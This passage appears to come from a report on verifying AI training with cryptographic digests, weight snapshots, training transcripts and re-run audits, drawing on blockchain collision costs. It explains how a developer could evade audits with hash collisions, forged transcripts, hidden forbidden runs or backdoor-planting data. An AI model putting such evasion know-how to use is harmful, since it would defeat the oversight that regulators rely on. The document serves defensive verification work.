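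The remaining disagreement was about whether to rely on procedure or on a longer digest. Andresen's procedure would have worked, but only if every wallet developer implemented it correctly. Wuille (2016), in the same discussion, admitted that nobody had known of the collision problem when Bitcoin adopted script addresses, and noted that the rest of Bitcoin aimed for 128 bits of strength. Bitcoin adopted the longer digest in 2017. The choice is easier for an auditor, because Bitcoin users pay a fee for every byte, whereas 12 extra bytes are negligible beside a 100-gigabyte checkpoint.

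BIP 141 also shows how a system can lose the benefit of a longer digest. It lets users wrap the 256-bit digest inside an old-style 160-bit one so that older wallets can pay the new script addresses. The wrapped form has the old 80-bit collision strength, because a dishonest partner can attack the outer digest. Bitcoin Cash, which split from Bitcoin in 2017, kept the short script digests. Bitcoin Cash Node's *BCHN Technical Bulletin 2022 06 09* (2022) calls their 80-bit strength a technical debt that limits script addresses to uses where nobody can exploit a collision.

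### Ethereum's response

Ethereum's developers faced the same 2^80 figure but could less easily lengthen their digests, because a longer address would affect every account. In *EIP-3607*, Feist, Khovratovich and van der Wijden (2021) considered an attacker who finds a contract and an ordinary account with the same address. Users would inspect the contract, find it safe and deposit money, which the attacker would then spend with the account's private key. Feist and colleagues estimated that finding such a pair would take about a year and about US$10 billion in hardware and electricity.

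Their remedy kept the existing addresses but made nodes reject any transaction sent from an address that already holds contract code, so the attacker's private key is useless once the contract is in place. Ethereum's main software adopted the rule. It caused almost no disruption, because no honest user needs an address with both a private key and contract code.

Even with this rule, users can lose money if they pay a contract's address before anyone has installed the code, if a reorganisation of recent blocks removes the code, or if the contract deletes itself while it still holds tokens. Feist and colleagues considered these attacks much harder and probably unprofitable. A discussion on Ethereum's research forum, *What would break if we lose address collision resistance?*, describes two people who stake money on a chess game and send it to a contract that does not exist yet. One player could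 prepare an address collision and take the stakes. The suggested fixes are to pay only a contract whose code matches a hash named in advance, or to publish the contract first.

In all of these cases, the address holds money but no code for the nodes to check. A registered checkpoint is similar until the audit, because the auditor has only the digest. An equivalent of EIP-3607, such as a rule that the first file shown for a digest is the only acceptable one, would prevent a swap after the audit. It would not stop a developer from choosing between two files before the audit, which is the case an auditor should worry about most.

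### What Bitcoin's hash rate shows about 2^80

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts the network's average rate between November 14 and 27, 2026 at 1,038 exahashes, or about 10^21 hashes, a second. This rate is estimated from how quickly blocks appear and from Bitcoin's difficulty setting, which fixes how many hashes a new block takes on average. At that speed the network computes 2^80 hashes in about 19 minutes, roughly the time it takes to produce two blocks. Heilman calculated that the same number of hashes took 19 days in January 2016.

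The same figures give a rough market price for 2^80 hashes. Miners earned 3.125 bitcoins per block, plus small fees, and the price of a bitcoin fell from about $64,000 to $60,000 over the period, so they were willing to compute that many hashes for about $400,000. Heilman, using a different method, estimates that an attacker with purpose-built chips would spend between $100,000 and $2 million on electricity for each collision between two scripts, a range that includes the market figure.

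Both are far below the $10 billion in EIP-3607, which includes buying the hardware. Each attempt at an Ethereum collision also involves deriving an account's address from a private key, which takes much more computation than a single hash. The figures therefore measure different costs. An attacker without the machine needs a large budget to build it, but further collisions cost little more than electricity.

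Bitcoin's hash rate proves that 2^80 hash computations are physically and commercially possible, but not that any single party could find a 160-bit collision now. The machines belong to many competing owners, and mining chips cannot search for colliding addresses or hash model files. *ColliderScript*, published in 2024, nevertheless describes a way to place new conditions on Bitcoin payments by having honest users find 160-bit collisions on purpose. Each payment would take about 2^86 hashes, or about 33 hours at the whole network's hash rate at the time.

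A developer attacking a 160-bit checkpoint digest would need its own chips. If these ran 10 to 100 times slower than mining chips, as Cankaya and colleagues expect for longer inputs, and costs rose in proportion, 2^81 hashes would cost about $8 million to $80 million, plus the cost of designing and making the chips. Though large for a thief, that sum is small for a company that spends billions on data centres, so an auditor of such a company should not accept a 160-bit digest.

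### How a developer differs from a thief

A blockchain thief can stay anonymous, try the same attack on many victims and collect the money as soon as it works. A developer under audit can be identified, has employees who might reveal an attempt, and usually has a contract or licence that it could lose. On these points the developer is the less dangerous attacker, since its losses from a failed attempt could far exceed the electricity bill.

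The potential gain is harder to compare. On a blockchain, an attacker can steal no more than the address holds, so a designer can weigh that amount against the cost of the attack. Rusty Russell, a Bitcoin developer who leaned towards the shorter digest in 2016, did this calculation. He assumed a $1 billion machine that could find a collision in 19 days, and an attacker with about one hour a year in which to steal $100 million. He gave the machine a 0.11% chance of success in that hour, which made the opportunity worth about $110,000. A search that started from nothing would have a chance of only about two in a million by the birthday formula, making the opportunity worth a few hundred dollars. Under either estimate, the attack would cost far more than its expected gain.

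An auditor cannot do the same calculation, because no ledger records the value of a false checkpoint. A single substitution might let a developer hide a forbidden training run, keep a licence or release a model months before its competitors, and could easily be worth more than the contents of any one Bitcoin address. The developer may also need to succeed only once, so the auditor cannot rely on repeated attempts to expose the developer.

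Every full Bitcoin node checks every block, but this does not protect the victim of a collision, because the thief's script has the right digest and all the nodes accept it. The theft does leave public evidence. The thief has to reveal the second script on the ledger, and the victim still has the first, so anyone can hash the two and see that they collide. Feist and colleagues relied on this kind of visibility when they judged that nobody had yet carried out their attack on Ethereum, since people would very likely have heard of it. An AI developer, by contrast, can show one of two colliding files to a single auditor under a confidentiality agreement and never show the other to anybody.

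### Would the risk of being caught deter a developer?

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that systems for checking AI agreements between rival states should be designed against a covert adversary. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced this term for a party that will cheat only if it expects to remain undetected. If p is the chance of detection, L the loss from being caught and G the expected gain, cheating does not pay when

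p × L > G.

A verifier can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose an auditor opens a random 1% of the registered checkpoints and compares each file with its digest. A developer that has replaced 100 of them with mismatched files has about a 63% chance of being caught, so it is deterred if being caught would lose it 1.6 times what it gains by cheating. A developer that has replaced only one has a 1% chance, so the loss would have to exceed 100 times the gain. Random checks therefore deter habitual cheating better than a single valuable substitution. An auditor who suspects a single substitution should always open the most important checkpoints.

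The loss also depends on whether anyone believes that the developer cheated. Cankaya points out that a failed hash check could result from a stray bit flip or a software error as easily as from an attempt to deceive. If developers can successfully blame a mismatch on something like a faulty disk half the time, the penalty has to double to have the same effect. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. A simpler rule may be enough for stored checkpoints. The developer would have to keep several copies, and failing to produce a matching file would count as a breach whatever the cause.

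The threat of detection deters substitution only when the substituted file does not match the registered digest. If the developer has found a collision, both files match, and comparing digests cannot expose the swap. In the formula, p is then zero, so no penalty, however large, would deter the developer if this were the only check. The search also carries little risk, because the developer runs it privately before registration. If it fails, the developer can register an honest file and lose only the money spent on the search.

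A successful collision can still leave evidence. The second file continues to exist, and there may also be records of the search, orders for unusual chips and people who know what the chips were for. If both files come to light, they are much stronger evidence than a mismatch, which a faulty disk could explain. Two different files do not share a full-length digest by accident, and an outsider could not have found a match for a file that the developer chose. The pair would therefore be close to proof that somebody at the developer had prepared it.

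An auditor can improve the odds of such a discovery with little extra work. Whenever the developer opens a file, the auditor can compute a second digest of it with an unrelated hash function and keep the result. If a regulator or another auditor later receives a file that matches the registered digest but not the second one, the mismatch exposes the collision. A developer that shows only the clean file and uses the other in secret would still escape detection, unless some other check revealed which model it was running.

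The covert-adversary model is therefore a good reason to sample files rather than inspect all of them, but not to shorten a digest. Halving the number of files an auditor opens roughly halves a small chance of detection, and a higher penalty can make up for that. Cutting a digest from 256 to 128 bits makes it feasible for the developer to reduce the chance of detection to zero. Cankaya likewise lists collision-resistant evidence as a requirement of the system, even though the developer it has to restrain is a covert adversary.

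### Which digest choices carry over to audits

A 160-bit digest, like that of a single-owner Bitcoin address, is suitable only for a developer protecting its own files, for instance by checking that a cloud host has not altered a stored checkpoint. An auditor is in the same position as the partner in a shared address, so the right model is the 256-bit digest that BIP 141 introduced for scripts. The same register usually serves both purposes, so it should use 256 bits throughout, without a shorter outer digest like the one that weakens wrapped Bitcoin addresses.

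Short digests remain useful as labels. Nomos' *Security Meaning and Risk Model* examines a blockchain design in which a proposed block lists each transaction by only the first b bits of its digest. The nodes already hold the pending transactions and use these short references to find them and rebuild the block. The block's header contains a root digest that commits to the full digests of all the transactions in order. If two transactions share a short reference and a node picks the wrong one, the root does not match and the node rejects the rebuilt block.

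A collision between short references therefore cannot change what the block contains, but it can waste time, because nodes may have to try several combinations or request missing data. Nomos warns that an attacker could cause these delays deliberately by computing about 2^b hashes for each reference it wants to match. If the references are short enough, the attacker could slow the network down with little computation.

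An audit register can use short references in the same way, as Anthropic's dashboard does with its twelve-character entries, as long as the auditor's software always compares the full digest before accepting a file. Confusion between short references would be less of a problem than on a blockchain, where any user can submit transactions, because the keeper of a register can refuse a new entry whose short reference is already in use, or print a few more characters of both digests.

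## Weight snapshots and training transcripts: the 2023 proposals

An auditor of AI training needs evidence about a process that ran for weeks in someone else's data centre. The idea of using digests for this goes back to two papers from 2023. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips should hash the model weights in their memory at random moments. Later that year, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested ways of checking a developer's account of the data it had used.

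Both papers build on a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for settling disputes over who owns a model. The trainer keeps a series of checkpoints, a list of the data points used between them, signatures of those points and the training settings. A verifier re-runs a few stretches of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. Later research showed that someone could forge such records with less computation than honest training requires.

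An audit is harder than an ownership dispute because the developer, unlike a thief who copied a finished model, has the true training record. The developer may also be willing to spend more than the original run cost to produce a convincing false record. Like Cankaya, Shavit treats the developer as a covert adversary.

### Hashing the weights at random moments

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards and put one on each chip. Every training step updates every shard. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would record a shard from time to time:

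1. At each clock cycle, with a very small probability, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. The chip copies its shard to the computer it is attached to, and the developer keeps the copy.
3. The firmware hashes the shard.
4. The firmware writes the digest to permanent memory that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the digest and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and resumes work only when the server acknowledges receipt.
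5. An inspector later reads the digest and asks the developer for the matching shard.
6. The developer also supplies a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints of the run) that accounts for that shard.

Storing digests on the chip suits a data centre with no outside connection. If the digests went to a server instead, a developer that blocked the messages would also stop its own training run.

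The snapshot times are random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. Letting a remote server choose the times would not solve this by itself because, as Shavit notes, the developer might swap the weights before passing on the server's signal.

The firmware also has to identify which part of the memory holds the weights and determine whether the chip is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Shavit had no general solution to the second problem and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt at first.

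### How many chips to inspect

A developer with physical access to a chip could tamper with its firmware, so Shavit adds random inspections. The inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads its log and looks for physical damage. Suppose a forbidden run takes H arithmetic operations and lasts T days, and inspectors visit once in that period. The developer owns C chips, each performing a operations a day and taking f snapshots a day on average. To catch the run with probability p, the inspectors must examine at least

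s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)))

chips. One row of Shavit's table applies this to a run the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022 that took 2.56 × 10^24 operations. On Nvidia's H100 chip, at 10^15 operations a second, that is about 29,600 chip-days, or 988 chips working for 30 days. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has a 0.99% chance of having taken part. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the participating chips hold at least one, so each inspection has a 0.94% chance of finding evidence. A 90% chance of finding at least one such chip takes 245 inspections every 30 days, or about 2,980 a year.

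Training on fewer chips for longer would lower the developer's chance of being caught by less than 5%. But a snapshot from early in a run cannot prove that the run exceeded the permitted size, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice that size.

The number of inspections needed grows with the number of chips and falls as the training run gets larger. Shavit estimates that detecting a run of 10^25 operations anywhere among 10 million faster chips would take 232,000 inspections a year, which would occupy about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

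The snapshots also slow training. In a run on 100,000 chips, some chip would take a snapshot about every nine seconds, and each pause could hold up all the others. Shavit expects hashing to add little overhead if the firmware can use the chip's own processing power. *Trusting What You Cannot See* does this for fine-tuning, hashing chunks in parallel on the accelerator.

### Is the snapshot the only match for its digest?

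The inspection arithmetic assumes that a developer cannot present the wrong weights and still match the digest. Shavit justifies this by writing that the original shard is the only input with that digest. This is literally false, since even a shard of one million 16-bit numbers has 2^16,000,000 possible values and a 256-bit digest has only 2^256. It holds in practice only while collisions are infeasible to find, which depends on the hash function and the length of its digest.

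Shavit specifies neither. The paper asks only for a "publicly-agreed cryptographic hash function", so the parties to an agreement would have to settle both before anyone could judge the scheme's strength. If they chose a 128-bit digest, a wealthy developer could afford to find a collision. Inspectors might then find the right chip and request the right file, but accept a different file with the same digest. The chance of exposing the violation would no longer be the 90% in the example above.

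The random timing gives some extra protection. Weights change with every training step, and the developer does not know which version the firmware will hash, so replacing a snapshot afterwards would normally require finding a second preimage. This protection is weaker for a chip that holds the same weights for days, such as one running a finished model. It does not cover the transcript, because the developer prepares and hashes those files itself. The scheme as a whole therefore needs collision resistance.

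A 256-bit digest would provide it while using only about 1.2 kilobytes of storage per chip each year, at one snapshot every ten days. Replacing a broken hash function would be much harder than in an ordinary register, because every chip would need new signed firmware, and Shavit warns that a developer might delay installing an update until shortly before an inspection. That is a good reason to have the firmware compute two unrelated digests from the start.

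### From a snapshot to a transcript

An inspector can learn almost nothing from a single shard about how the developer trained the model. Shavit proposes requiring the developer to explain the training with a transcript, without revealing trade secrets. The developer first gives the verifier only digests of the settings, the checkpoints and the data. Later it loads the files into a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster hashes the files, compares the results with the digests, re-runs the segments of training that the verifier has chosen and reports only whether the developer passed. Re-running does not reproduce the weights bit for bit, so the comparison between the re-run weights and the checkpoints has to allow a small difference.

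Shavit calls the problem of designing a reliable test Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A good protocol would take few resources to run, while producing a false transcript would take a great many. Shavit left the problem unsolved but suggested two ways to make forgery harder. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, so that a developer would have to commit to a transcript without knowing every test it would face. The developer could also hash its settings and data before training and have the firmware log the digest, which would fix its account before it knew which weights the firmware would capture. Hashing the data in advance does not carry over easily to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its training data during training.

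### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues took on a narrower problem, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data: showing which data produced a given set of weights. They assume that the verifier may see the data, the weights and the code. Before training, the developer hashes every data point, joins the digests in order, adds a 32-bit number r of its own choice and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

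Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The result, s, seeds two public random-number generators. One sets the model's starting weights, and the other sets the order of the data. The last points in that order stay out of training as a validation set. The number r lets the developer run several experiments on the same data.

Changing one bit of one data point changes the seed, the starting weights and the entire order of the training data. A developer therefore cannot easily find a false dataset that leads to checkpoints it already has. The order of the data leaves traces in the checkpoints, so training itself fixes the commitment and the developer does not need to register the seed with anyone beforehand.

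Choi and colleagues also leave the hash function and digest length open. They treat the function as a random oracle, an idealised function with perfectly random outputs, and acknowledge that no real function is one. Two datasets with the same seed would also have the same order and starting weights, so the verifier would need other tests to tell them apart.

Those tests rely on temporary overfitting. Just after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it with the loss, a score that is lower when the model predicts better:

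memorization of a data point = average loss on the validation set − loss on that point.

To check the declared order, the verifier samples points from one segment of the transcript and counts how many show a larger jump in memorization at the next checkpoint than the median for the whole dataset. If that order were false, about half would, and the probability of finding 560 or more in a sample of 1,000 would be about one in 12,000.

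A similar comparison limits how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. Skipped points behave like validation points because the model has seen neither. Suppose 5% of the declared training points fall in the same range as the tenth of validation points with the smallest jumps. Then the developer can have skipped at most about half of the declared points.

Undeclared data is harder to detect because the verifier does not know which points to test. Choi and colleagues instead have the verifier look for unusually large changes in the weights between two checkpoints, then re-run those segments of training and a few others chosen at random.

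They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The memorization effect was clearer in larger models, and in the smallest Pythia model it had faded by the end of training. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to distinguish honest segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5%. The memorization test did not detect the addition of 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% more from a different source, but both additions caused visible jumps in the weights.

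The new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute. They amount to computing the loss four times on 1% of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same data point. Re-running just one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run takes 5.6% of the training compute, over four times as much as all the new tests together.

Choi and colleagues do not claim their protocol is secure against every form of cheating. It can miss small amounts of added data, which may be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), and it does not apply to reinforcement learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both limits and adds that handing over data, weights and code may raise security and intellectual-property concerns. The experiments support using the tests to choose which segments to re-run, but passing the tests is weak evidence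 that a developer used no forbidden data.

### An unchanged record and a true one

Suppose a developer trains on forbidden data, writes a transcript that lists only permitted data and registers its SHA-256 digest the same day. Five years later, the file still matches the digest. The auditor can be sure that nobody has altered the transcript since it was registered, but it was false from the start. A longer digest or a second hash function would make it harder to alter the transcript undetected, but wouldn't help the auditor discover the omitted data.

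To check whether a transcript is true, an auditor needs evidence that the developer could not simply write down. Shavit's snapshots are one source, because firmware takes them during training. The memorization tests add another by looking for traces of the declared data in the weights. The auditor can also re-run a segment to see whether the declared steps lead from one checkpoint to the next.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) fabricated records of training runs by replaying genuine statistics. None of the statistical detectors they tried could tell these records from those of honest runs, but re-running parts of the training could. In their system, the trainer commits to its checkpoints after every epoch (one pass through the data), and the verifier then re-runs k randomly chosen segments. If a fraction q of the segments is wholly fabricated, the chance of catching at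 least one is at least 1 − (1 − q)^k. With a tenth of them fabricated and 20 re-run, this lower bound is about 88%. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, so the experiments are weak evidence of how much computation the method would need for a large language model.

A commitment can also be stronger evidence if it is made before training. A developer that registers a transcript only after training can adapt the whole account to the finished weights, whereas registering the data and settings beforehand fixes part of that account. The earlier digest does not prove that the developer followed the plan, but a false plan is much harder to reconcile with the resulting checkpoints.

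### What researchers have built since

The chip firmware is still a design, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of proof as needing research and development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a possible shortcut, a separate secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure that could save snapshots of a chip's memory. They thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, many of which lack the security features that Shavit's firmware needs. They were less optimistic about the neutral cluster, calling mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

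Software has advanced further. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step in a signed chain and replays about 1% of the steps to check them. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. Replay alone has a 1% chance of catching a single false step, but a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps. The system also reliably detected added data, which the method of Choi and colleagues did not.

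Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the trainer cannot find collisions, which Shavit left implicit, and they specify BLAKE3 as their hash function. To save time, they hash a projection, a smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights, instead of hashing all the weights at every step. Many different sets of weights have the same projection and would therefore give the same digest, whatever its length. Liu and Sharma argue that an undeclared change would either alter the projection or affect so many weights that a replay would probably expose it. They hash the full weights of any checkpoint that the trainer releases.

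The proposal's practical version replaces chip firmware with a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computers. This works only if the trainer cannot forge or modify the program. That may be a reasonable assumption for a research leaderboard, the intended use, but it is much riskier for a large AI company or a government.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust such a program. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. In 2023 Shavit considered these proofs too slow for training models with billions of parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step on committed data and weights and can combine the proofs into one certificate for a whole run. Fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a fixed model is the natural place to start. Such a proof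 would establish that the record of the steps is accurate as well as unchanged, but it would still depend on binding commitments to the data and weights. Speed remains a problem. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters.

Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include some way of auditing declared training runs. Four include cryptographic proofs of training, three include re-running declared workloads, and two include both. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in starting with a simpler check that chips are only running permitted models and not training new ones. Verifiers would then probably start with digests of finished models, whose weights stay the same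 from day to day, and move to training snapshots later.

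## Checkpoint hashes in re-run training: exact matches and rounding differences

The most direct way to test a training transcript is to repeat part of the run, but the resulting digest rarely matches the developer's. The auditor loads a registered checkpoint, carries out the declared steps and hashes the resulting weights. If even one bit differs from the developer's next checkpoint, the two digests look unrelated, so comparing them doesn't show how large the difference is. An honest re-run on another type of chip will usually fail the check, just as a forged record would.

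This problem arises only when the auditor recomputes the weights. Copying a stored checkpoint preserves every bit.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every operation. The order of additions can therefore change a sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

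*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in the number formats that real chips use. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 and rounding the total to 16 bits gives 23.375 in one order and 23.390625 in another. The exact sum lies almost halfway between those values, so a tiny error in the 32-bit total determines which way it rounds. The two results differ only in their last bit, but storing one instead of the other in a checkpoint changes the checkpoint's digest.

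Every training step involves a huge number of such sums, and chips with different numbers of cores divide them up differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that software libraries also choose different procedures for different chips, and that Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. *CertiSum* (2026) found that running a language model on four chips instead of two changed its training loss and output.

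*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism (the same result every time on the same hardware) from bitwise reproducibility (the same result on different hardware too). The "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software provides only determinism. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of chip, but the same run on three types of chip produced three different models.

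The simplest solution is therefore for the auditor to use the same chips, software and layout as the developer. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that making training deterministic adds 1.6% to 8.2% to training time for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight identical chips. They warn that it would cut communication speed by 64% to 89% for one common way of dividing larger models among chips. The auditor would also have to keep the old hardware running for as long as it might want to repeat the training.

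Another solution is to accept weights that are close to the developer's but not identical. Proof-of-Learning did this, but Srivastava and colleagues cite later work showing that a forger could pass the check by staying within the permitted difference.

### Merkle trees and the shortest digest

A developer with many checkpoints can commit to all of them by registering only the root of a Merkle tree. With eight checkpoints, the tree's leaves are their eight digests, and hashing these in pairs gives four digests, then two, and finally one, which is the root.

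To show that a file is the third checkpoint, the developer supplies the file and three digests: the leaf for the fourth checkpoint, the digest covering the first two, and the digest covering the last four. The auditor hashes the file, combines the result with each digest in turn, and checks that the final digest matches the registered root. A tree with a million leaves requires only 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *OVIG* (2026) registers roots for the starting model and the data before training. It also hashes each item together with its position, so that the leaf fixes the item's place in the order.

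If a developer could present two different files as the third checkpoint under the same root, two different inputs must have produced the same digest somewhere between the files and the root. The tree is therefore binding only if the developer cannot find a collision at any level, and the level with the shortest digests is the easiest to attack. With 128-bit leaves and a 256-bit root, a developer could prepare two checkpoints with the same leaf in about 2^64 computations, and every digest above that leaf would also be the same.

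Shortening the leaves would save very little. A million full-length SHA-256 leaves take up 32 megabytes, about a three-thousandth of a single 100-gigabyte checkpoint.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues use a Merkle tree to compare two complete training runs. The trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between chips first appear in the lowest bits, so rounding usually removes them. But if the two 64-bit results fall on either side of the halfway point between two 32-bit values, the trainer and the auditor round in opposite directions and the runs diverge. To prevent this, the trainer gives the auditor a record of its rounding.

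The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded each value near a halfway point, and the auditor rounds the same way. For values already very close to a 32-bit number, the trainer logs that the auditor should ignore the direction, because the trainer's value may be just above that number and the auditor's just below it. Both would round to that number without the log, but copying "down" would push the auditor's value to the next number below.

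The trainer hashes its weights with SHA-256 at regular intervals and builds a tree from the digests. The auditor repeats the training with the log and builds its own. If the roots match, the audit ends. Otherwise the two parties search for the first disagreement:

1. They compare the digests that cover the first half of the run.
2. If these differ, they continue with the first half. If not, they continue with the second.
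3. They keep halving the range until they reach the last checkpoint on which they agree and the next one, on which they disagree.

With 1,024 checkpoints, a binary search finds the first mismatched digest in ten comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then repeat the one disputed training interval to see who is right. A trainer that refuses to reveal a digest fails the audit.

The method produced identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia chips (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, for 100 passes through 50,000 images, and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. Rounding without the log did not prevent the runs from diverging. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the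 auditor.

The digests take only kilobytes, but the rounding log is large. Packing five entries into each byte and compressing the file reduced it to 96 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. Saving GPT-2's weights at every step, as Proof-of-Learning would require for comparable accuracy, takes 2.78 gigabytes per step. Still, at 96 megabytes per step, the full ResNet-50 run would produce about 7.5 terabytes of logs for a model that fits in 92 megabytes. Nearly all of this log is unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, out of 92 million logged for GPT-2 and 456 million for ResNet-50, but nobody could predict which ones.

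A dishonest trainer that knew which chip the auditor would use could also choose its rounding directions to favour one outcome. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little freedom, since every model it could produce this way still comes from the agreed data and settings. The auditor can limit that freedom further by revealing its choice of chip only after the trainer has registered a digest of the log.

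The cost of the audit is a bigger obstacle for a large AI company, because the auditor has to repeat the whole run. The published version also does not cover training spread over many chips.

### Fixing the order of operations

The log would be unnecessary if every chip added numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that enforces this. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many terms, which RepOps adds in a fixed order. A chip can still work on different entries at the same time.

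This slows training because it makes less use of a chip's ability to work in parallel. A one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer to train on an A100, a data-centre chip, and nearly five times as long on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter version took a little over twice as long. Arun and colleagues point out that their method, unlike that of Srivastava and colleagues, does not assume that errors stay within the lowest bits, which nobody can guarantee. However, RepOps works only in 32-bit precision and on one chip at a time, while developers train large models in lower precision on thousands of chips.

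Later projects address both limits. *CertiSum* aims to produce identical results in a 4-bit format, even when the chips come from different vendors or the model is divided differently. *OPEN-1B* comes with a tool that lets anyone use Nvidia chips, ordinary processors or Apple computers to audit any step of its pretraining run.

Verde is a procedure for settling disputes between companies that did the same computation for a client. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the client accepts a wrong answer, and if they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute begins.

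Hashing an eight-billion-parameter model and its optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps beside the weights) takes about 15 seconds, so Verde does not do it at every step. Instead, each company saves a limited number of checkpoints. A referee finds the interval in which their digests diverge, and the companies repeat only that interval with closer checkpoints. This process continues until the interval is a single step. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the companies repeat less than 6% of the training and store a few hundred gigabytes. Using 100 reduces the repeated training to about 1% but increases storage to a few terabytes.

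The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a single matrix multiplication, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. Each leaf of the tree is the digest of a record describing one operation, and the record contains digests of the operation's inputs and outputs. Arun and colleagues call for a collision-resistant function such as SHA-256. A full-length root would not fix truncated digests inside the records, because a company could find two sets of numbers with the same short digest and use either one without changing the record.

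### Exact digests with approximate comparison

AFTUNE, the auditing scheme in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, doesn't need identical re-runs because it uses digests only for stored data. It divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and the cloud provider saves and hashes the numbers at the edges of each block. An auditor later picks some blocks to check in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that the provider cannot read or alter. For each block, the environment hashes the saved numbers, which must match their digests exactly, and repeats the computation, whose result only has to come close to the saved output.

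The exact check shows that the provider has not altered its records, and the approximate one shows that the recorded computation is correct. AFTUNE uses BLAKE3 or SHA-256 and computes the digest of a large array X from the digests h₁ to hₘ of its chunks:

H(X) = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₘ)

This is a tree with a single layer of leaves, so its binding also depends on the shortest digest. Suppose a provider split a 100-gigabyte checkpoint into 100,000 chunks and cut each chunk's digest to 128 bits. Preparing two versions of one chunk with the same digest would take about 2^64 computations. Replacing the whole model would take a collision for every chunk, or about 2^81 computations, which is still far below the 2^128 that a full-length final digest suggests. Attacks on hash functions are outside the scheme's scope, so an auditor has to insist on full-length digests at both levels.

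An approximate check can miss tampering that is smaller than the difference it permits. In tests with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, ordinary rounding errors in a model's intermediate results could be as large as the changes needed to manipulate its answers, so an attacker could hide such changes when the model answers queries. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Planting a backdoor in the weights during training required changes far larger than the rounding errors, even in bfloat16. This supports using an approximate check for training, at least against the kinds of attack tested.

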